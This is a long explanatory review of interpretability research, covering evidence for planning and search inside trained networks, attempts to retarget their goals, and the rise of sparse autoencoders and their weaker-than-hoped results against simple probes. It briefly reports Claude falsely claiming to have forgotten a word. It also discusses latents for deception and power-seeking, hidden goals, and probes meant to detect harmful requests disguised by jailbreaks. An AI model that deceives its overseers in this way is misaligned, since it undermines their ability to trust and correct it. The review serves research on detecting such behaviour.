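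So in these positions Leela represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does consider alternative lines, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied widely between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned priors, its general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

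Jenner and colleagues disrupted Leela's look-ahead but did not test whether it would work equally well for a new objective, such as losing its queen as quickly as possible. Chess was also a favourable place to find look-ahead, because this version of Leela had learned from the results of an earlier model's external search.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network on the game by reinforcement learning, without building in a planner or a model of the rules. The network solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move. The research organisation FAR AI later released a copy as a test case for work on inner alignment. *Pacing Outside the Box*, which announced the release, called the copy a mesa-optimiser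 but said it was unclear whether the network would behave as a utility maximiser.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a network of this design. For each square, the probes predicted which direction the agent would next enter it from and which direction it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, its plans became more accurate.

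They then altered the agent's plans in 200 levels where it could walk a short or a long route, and in 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for moving along the long route to the activations at the start of that route. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

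| Edit, at the network's last layer | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the box's route succeeded less often at the first layer (56.2% of the time). Even so, over a whole level, the agent competently carried out a plan that the researchers had chosen. The boxes still ended up on the usual targets, so the edits changed the agent's plan but not its objective.

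*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network makes its plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store routes. If a box must go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%.

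The network builds a route as follows:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by activating the squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend these fragments one square at a time, straight ahead or round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route that runs into them and weaken it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

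The team tested the third step by forcing the activations at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimisers exist. In their account, the strength of a route's activations serves roughly as an estimate of its value. This learned value differs from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step, because the channels do not record a route's length. The network generally picks short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

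This is the best evidence so far of search inside a trained network, but it is weaker evidence that the search could be given a new target. Several channels mark where the targets are, and someone could try to mark a different square. As with the cheese channels, though, the edit might only give the network wrong information about where a target is. The tendency to take boxes to targets seems to lie in the weights that start routes beside targets, and those weights are part of the planner. Taufeeque and colleagues did not try to make the network plan for any other goal.

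### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports finding a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team used circuit tracing, which approximates part of a model with more readable components, and found representations of the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

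Suppressing the model's representation of "rabbit" at the line break made it write a different line, ending in "habit". That representation also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, so the model was preparing for the ending as well as predicting it. In 25 other poems, the team inserted the representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

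Here researchers did replace a target, and the model wrote a sensible line that reached the new one. But the target was a single word only a few words ahead. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the new line broke the rhyme the model was supposed to produce. The team also found planned words in only about half the poems examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

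Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a word as planned only if the model's representation of it influenced both the words leading up to it and its own appearance. The largest model met this standard in a simple case: when asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" in advance and so chose "an" over "a". Suppressing representations of planned words made "an" less likely in such sentences.

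Couplets were harder for the models. When steered towards a new rhyme, the larger models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the largest model. But the lines written under steering suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models mostly represented the sound they needed without building the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models had learned separate planning abilities for separate tasks, which is evidence against a single general-purpose search, at least in models of this size.

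### Giving a coding model a different task

In the experiment closest to retargeting, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, November 2026). They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next task. From that output, they could get a correct description of the task over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began writing the code for it.

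They then took pairs of prompts with the same completed tasks but a different next task. While the model worked on one prompt, a wider set of 250 heads read the task list from the other, and the rest of the network read the original. The model wrote code for the other prompt's task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages. Because the new code had to use different words and syntax, the heads must have passed on what to do rather than tokens to copy.

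So the same machinery worked competently toward a new target. But the target the researchers replaced was an instruction in the prompt, and they did not show that the model chose its code by searching through alternatives. They also report that models of this size do not reliably persist with such a task when something gets in the way, which a system with a goal should do.

### Why an agent's plan is not in one place

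The coding model did not store its current task and carry it forward from token to token. The Sokoban network can store a plan between moves because it is recurrent. The coding model is a transformer, which makes a separate pass through its layers for each token. A later token can use an earlier one's results only through attention, which moves them up at least one layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues could read the task only after layer 40 of 64, so the model could pass it on at most 24 times. Yet the model routinely stayed on a task for more than 30 tokens. They propose that it keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out again what remains to be done.

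Written reasoning and tool calls spread a plan out further. A coding agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, write down a likely cause, edit a file and run the tests again. No single pass can contain the whole plan, because the later steps depend on an error message the agent has not yet seen. The agent can also compare and abandon options in writing, so part of the search takes place in the text. Someone who edited the agent's activations to change its aim would probably have to repeat the edit at every pass, and the agent could still read its old aim in its instructions and notes.

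Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed part of this shift in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids described in text. The model reasoned in writing before each move. Its activations held more information about the layout and about moves several steps ahead before this reasoning, and more about the next move after it. The researchers used probes to measure this information, so the results do not show that the agent used the longer plans.

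The agent's behaviour also suggests that it was not simply searching for the best route to its target. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door, but when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

### How well the assumption has held up

In 2022, Shah doubted that trained networks would rely much on search. The Sokoban results are evidence against this view, at least for a game that requires planning. They support his other suspicion, that a search would be closely tuned to the goal it was trained on. None of these experiments replaced the objective a network had learned in training with a new one that the network then pursued competently.

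However, they were not a very demanding test of Wentworth's view, because he expected general-purpose search in systems that face many unfamiliar problems, and a network that only plays Sokoban has little use for it. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it further, because bad planning has consequences for a model trained that way. A more direct test would be to edit a network like the Sokoban agent so that it pushes boxes to another kind of square while the usual targets are still visible, then check whether it solves new levels about as often as before.

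The easiest part of a language model to retarget is the part that follows instructions, and people can already do that by writing a different prompt. None of these studies located what Wentworth wanted to change, which is whatever determines what a model pursues when its instructions and its learned goals conflict.

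## Why did sparse autoencoders raise hopes in 2023 and 2024?

Probes and steering vectors only find concepts that researchers think to look for, and a model's hidden goal may not be one of them. A complete list of the model's features would avoid this problem, but researchers could not make one by examining individual neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model with a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In 2023 and 2024, sparse autoencoders seemed to separate such mixtures into parts with one meaning each, first in tiny models and then in commercial ones.

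### Packing features into too few neurons

In 2020, researchers only suspected that neural networks use superposition, the sharing of neurons between features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it occurs in small networks trained on artificial data.

A layer with two neurons can hold only two directions at right angles. To store a third feature, the network has to use directions that are not all at right angles. Suppose it represents legal text as (1, 0), recipes as (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120° apart. A later layer can estimate how strongly each feature is present by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's direction.

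| Features present | Activations | Reading for law | Reading for recipes | Reading for poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Law and recipes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elhage and colleagues use the term "interference" for the effect of one feature on another's reading. In the first row, this interference is harmless if the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do. In the second row, law and recipes each appear at half their true strength, and in the third, the features cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. It also produces polysemantic neurons, since the first neuron's activation depends on all three features.

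In the experiments, a network had to compress a list of feature strengths *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* contains the features' directions, *b* is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The team gave the network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' readings, and a negative *b* can cancel this. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features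 than they had dimensions.

Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a stored feature is useful only if the network can read it back and compute with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that for some families of simple logical tasks, a network needs wider layers to compute the answers than to store them. Elhage and colleagues did find that small networks could calculate absolute values in superposition. They said it was very unclear how much their results applied to real networks, and new work on individual neurons reopened that question in 2026.

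Researchers cared about superposition mainly because of safety. If they could identify every feature in a network, they might be able to show that it contained no circuit for, say, deliberate deception. They might also catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Anthropic's team first tried to train networks without superposition, but gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the network must guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the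 loss is ln 2, about 0.69. So even without superposition, training can favour a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team turned instead to finding the overlapping directions in ordinary networks. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes a language model's activations *x* and describes them using a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in *x*. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, decides how active each latent *i* should be:

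*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

The second part, the decoder, multiplies each latent's activation by its direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts all of these except *x* to reduce a loss, averaged over a huge number of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *f*ₘ‖*d*ₘ‖)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalises latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because otherwise training could reduce it by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

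Suppose that *x* = (2, 3, 1), *c* is zero, and the dictionary has four latents:

| Latent | Encoder weights *w* | Constant *b* | Activation *f* | Direction *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.1 | 3.5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

For latent D, the encoder calculates 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 3.5. For A and B it gets −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The decoder then adds 1 × (0, 0, 1) to 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (2.1, 2.8, 1), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.05 and the latent activations add up to 4.5, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50. The autoencoder could reproduce *x* perfectly by setting A, B and C to 2, 3 and 1, but the loss would be 0.60. Training therefore favours the description with two latents, even though it is slightly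 inaccurate.

The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers work out what a latent represents after training, by reading the text that activates it or asking a language model to describe that text. They hoped that if a network stores sparse features as directions, the shortest accurate descriptions of its activations would use those features.

### Results in small models

Two groups published results on language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To rate a latent, they had a language model describe the text that activated it, then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five latents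 in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The best descriptions included "instances of the letter 'W'", while a latent for legal terms scored 0.19.

On average, latents scored much higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream or directions from older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The team also tested latents on the task of Wang and colleagues, in which a model must work out who received something. To change the model's answer, they had to edit fewer latents than directions from principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data.

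Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The model was tiny, but earlier work on transformer circuits had made little progress on MLPs. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One of the autoencoder's latents responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it most strongly. No single neuron behaved similarly. When the team prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 and set the latent to its maximum, the model continued in Arabic script. An autoencoder for a second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching latent.

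To find out whether such examples were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant he could not guess what they represented. For latents it was 12, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to judge which next tokens they made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

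These results don't show how much of the MLP the latents explain, which the team called the question they were least able to answer. As a rough measure, they replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They expected each further improvement to need more latents than the last. To check whether the latents described patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned, they shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short summary of the research, said it provided "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand".

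### Sparse autoencoders in commercial models

The main doubt was whether the method would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. The loss fell steadily and predictably as the team used more computing power, which suggested that even more would produce better autoencoders.

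The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated on mentions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude, which Willison called "delightful" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

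Other latents represented more abstract concepts. One was active for many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not for spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Turning it up made Claude report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Claude ignore a real error, and in one case rewrite the code without the bug.

The team also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and "biding time". Fixing a latent for scam emails at a high value made Claude write one, despite its safety training. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When they set that latent to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. This suggested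 a way to detect and correct dishonesty, though Claude may have been mistaken about its abilities rather than lying.

These experiments resemble the earlier work on steering, but the researchers did not have to choose the concepts before training the autoencoder. For several latents, they also tried to make a steering vector by subtracting activations on the same few examples they had used to find the latent. Most of these vectors did not have the intended effect, even where the latent did. The team cautioned that steering vectors might do better with more examples.

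Other companies soon scaled up the method. In June 2024, OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. It kept only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token, instead of using a sparsity penalty, which makes latents less active than they should be. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents. It covered every layer of two open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and let researchers without much computing power study them too.

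### The hope of listing a model's goals

These results revived the hope of a complete list of a model's features. Cunningham and colleagues saw their work as a possible step towards "enumerative safety", a guarantee based on such a list that a model would not, for example, deceive people. If a model's goal was one of its features, the list would include it even if nobody had suspected it, and researchers could then monitor or perhaps change it. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know which latents were active when people asked Claude about its goals and values, and which were active in a model trained to hide harmful behaviour. They also hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that behaved well in training would do so after release.

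The researchers were much more cautious about what they had already achieved. They wrote that their work did not show that any of the latents were useful for safety, and they distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A latent for power-seeking, for example, may be active because the model is processing text about a coup. When they asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the active latents included ones for ghosts, for insincerely saying "I'm fine", and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They noted that this did not mean Claude had malicious goals, since it might use the concept of a dangerous AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

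The list was also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have their own latent. The team estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents, and their largest had about 12 million. They thought they might have missed the vast majority of Claude's features. Finding all of them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

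The rarest concepts are a particular problem for safety, because a hidden goal might affect a model's activations only in unusual situations, which the autoencoder's training data might not include. There was some reason to hope this would not matter. The autoencoder's latents worked on images, and they often responded both to discussions of a concept and to actual examples of it, so a latent learned from discussions of deception might also detect actual deception. Templeton and colleagues called this evidence very preliminary.

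### Circuit tracing

Even a complete list of concepts would not explain how a model uses them. Templeton and colleagues began to study this by asking Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed latents one at a time to see which contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento". The top five represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which suggests that Claude worked through the intermediate facts. A latent's activity was a poor guide to its contribution, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. But the team studied only one layer and described the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

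*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic's team, introduces a way to follow such steps through a whole model. In its replacement model, a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A computation that the original model spreads over several layers can then appear as a single step.

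The team uses the replacement model to draw an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. They run the original model and record where its attention heads look, and how far the transcoder's outputs differ from those of the real MLPs.
2. They run the replacement model with the same attention patterns, and add the recorded differences back in as errors. On this prompt, it now gives exactly the same output as the original.
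3. They draw a point for each input token, active latent, error and likely output, and calculate the direct effect of each point on later ones.
4. They remove the points and links that matter least, and group latents with similar meanings.
5. They suppress or strengthen some of the latents in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the question about Bryant, a graph might link a latent for Los Angeles to one for California, and the California latent to "Sacramento". If the Los Angeles latent has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of the California latent, the first link has a strength of 0.8. The transcoder's errors also have links, which show how much of the answer comes from parts of the computation that it missed.

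The team first tested the method on an 18-layer model, then used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it planned its rhymes. They also reported that they could sometimes detect worrying reasoning that was not clear from the model's answers, which is close to the kind of audit Olah had hoped for in 2019.

In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), Anthropic announced free software for making the graphs, which it said "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such results, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later replicated and extended the work. The graphs copied attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain these patterns in terms of the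 latents that produce them.

Anthropic's team said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples came from these successes. This was a large advance on spending months studying ten neurons, but far short of explaining nearly all of a model's computation. Each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers looking for a hidden goal would first need to find a prompt on which that goal affected the model's output.

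## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested against simple methods?

Until late 2024, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how easy their latents were to understand and how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. Neither measure shows whether the latents match the model's own features, and nobody has a list of those features to check against. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams, some with members in common, ran the kind of test Stephen Casper had called for in 2023. They compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better.

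### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried it on two of Google's small Gemma models, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to biological weapons. Since a model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, the team kept only the questions each model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

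The team looked for latents that were often active on text about bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. In one example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero did not change the answer, but setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with high confidence.

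The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes a model to distort its activations on dangerous text while preserving them on ordinary text. Both methods could remove a similar share of the correct answers. The autoencoder did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as geography and American history, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the technique for intervening with them would have to improve before the method could compete.

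To check whether the latents' directions mattered, they also tried changing a random latent whenever a biology latent became active. Unlearning became much less effective in the newer model but worked just as well in the older one. In the older model, the autoencoder may therefore only have been detecting the subject, after which almost any large change would spoil the answer.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

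A much broader test came from Stanford in January 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection of autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The test examples included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

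The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the user's instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over both models.

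| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The poor detection score seems to be due mostly to the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is close to the linear probe's score but hardly better than the score from counting words. The descriptions still matter, because people would rely on them when searching a dictionary for signs of danger. Choosing latents with the training examples did not improve steering.

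Later work found that AxBench had underestimated how well latents can steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that affect the output. When they turned up a latent that responded to the word "primary", the model eventually repeated only "school". When they turned up one that promoted "hair", the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. To find latents that affect the output, Arad and colleagues turned up each latent on a neutral prompt and measured whether the words it was supposed to promote became more likely.

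When Arad and colleagues kept only the latents that did best on this test, the steering scores at two layers of the larger Gemma model were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. These scores were close to LoRA's (0.602 and 0.580), but prompting scored 1.07 at both layers. The filter accounts for only part of the improvement over AxBench, because the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 without it. At the second layer, most of the improvement came from other differences in how they ran the steering evaluation. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts.

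In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", to choose and describe latents. They kept the 50 best matches, and for several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA. Prompting was still better, and they described steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model. Their method also needs labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. How best to choose latents is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly correlated with the desired behaviour does not give the best steering.

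### Probing with poor data

Linear probes do well when they have plenty of labelled examples, so a fairer test of sparse autoencoders might use conditions in which probes struggle. A probe on a model's activations has thousands of weights to set, so with few examples it can easily fit coincidental patterns. If an autoencoder's latents represent meaningful concepts, a probe that can use only a few of them should be less prone to this.

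Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression (a standard way of fitting a linear probe), picked the one that did best on validation examples, and measured how it did on new ones. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes added to the options. If the probes were useful, adding them should have improved the results.

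With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result became slightly worse. The team then tried four harder conditions:

- **Few examples.** They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no average improvement at any size.
- **Unbalanced examples.** They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, again without any average improvement.
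- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Here they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because wrong labels would also have spoiled the choice of tool. The autoencoder probe was no better on average.
- **Changed test data.** On eight datasets, they altered the test examples, for instance by translating them. The autoencoder probes often coped worse than logistic regression.

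In one of the translated datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text (on the same scale as AxBench's detection score) but 0.64 on French text, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had worked in several languages, but evidently not all latents do.

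Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can make autoencoders look useful. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task when the probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team had used only the last token, and autoencoder probes had won on 2.2% of datasets. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After the team built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

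### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that other methods could not. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful user requests, a task that matters for safety. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent.

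The team wanted to train a probe that would still work on unfamiliar prompts. For training data, they combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

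The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 of the same kinds. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. The team expected probes on a few latents to do best on this last set. They thought harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that using latents for these concepts would keep a probe from relying on accidental patterns in the training data.

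All the probes read Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. The results were the opposite of what the team had predicted:

| Probe | Examples like the training data | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe, using all the activations | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the dense probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

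The autoencoders might have been at a disadvantage because their training data did not include conversations in which the model replied. The team therefore fine-tuned them on such conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. Training new autoencoders on conversations from the start worked no better.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every latent, so if it scored lower than a probe on the original activations, the autoencoder had lost relevant information. It scored less than 0.002 lower on examples like the training data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoder. The probe therefore needed the lost information mainly when the prompts changed, which is when a safety monitor is most useful.

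Smith and colleagues were not sure why their prediction had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or not at all. The autoencoders may also have learned latents for accidental patterns in the data, in which case a probe could have relied on those instead of the meaningful ones. It was also hard to beat the dense probe, which left almost no room for improvement. Even so, a method that had found the model's main concepts should have come closer to matching it.

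### Do latents match anything the model uses?

These failures could mean that autoencoders find the model's features but the features are not very useful for such tasks. Other evidence, however, suggests that many latents do not match the model's features.

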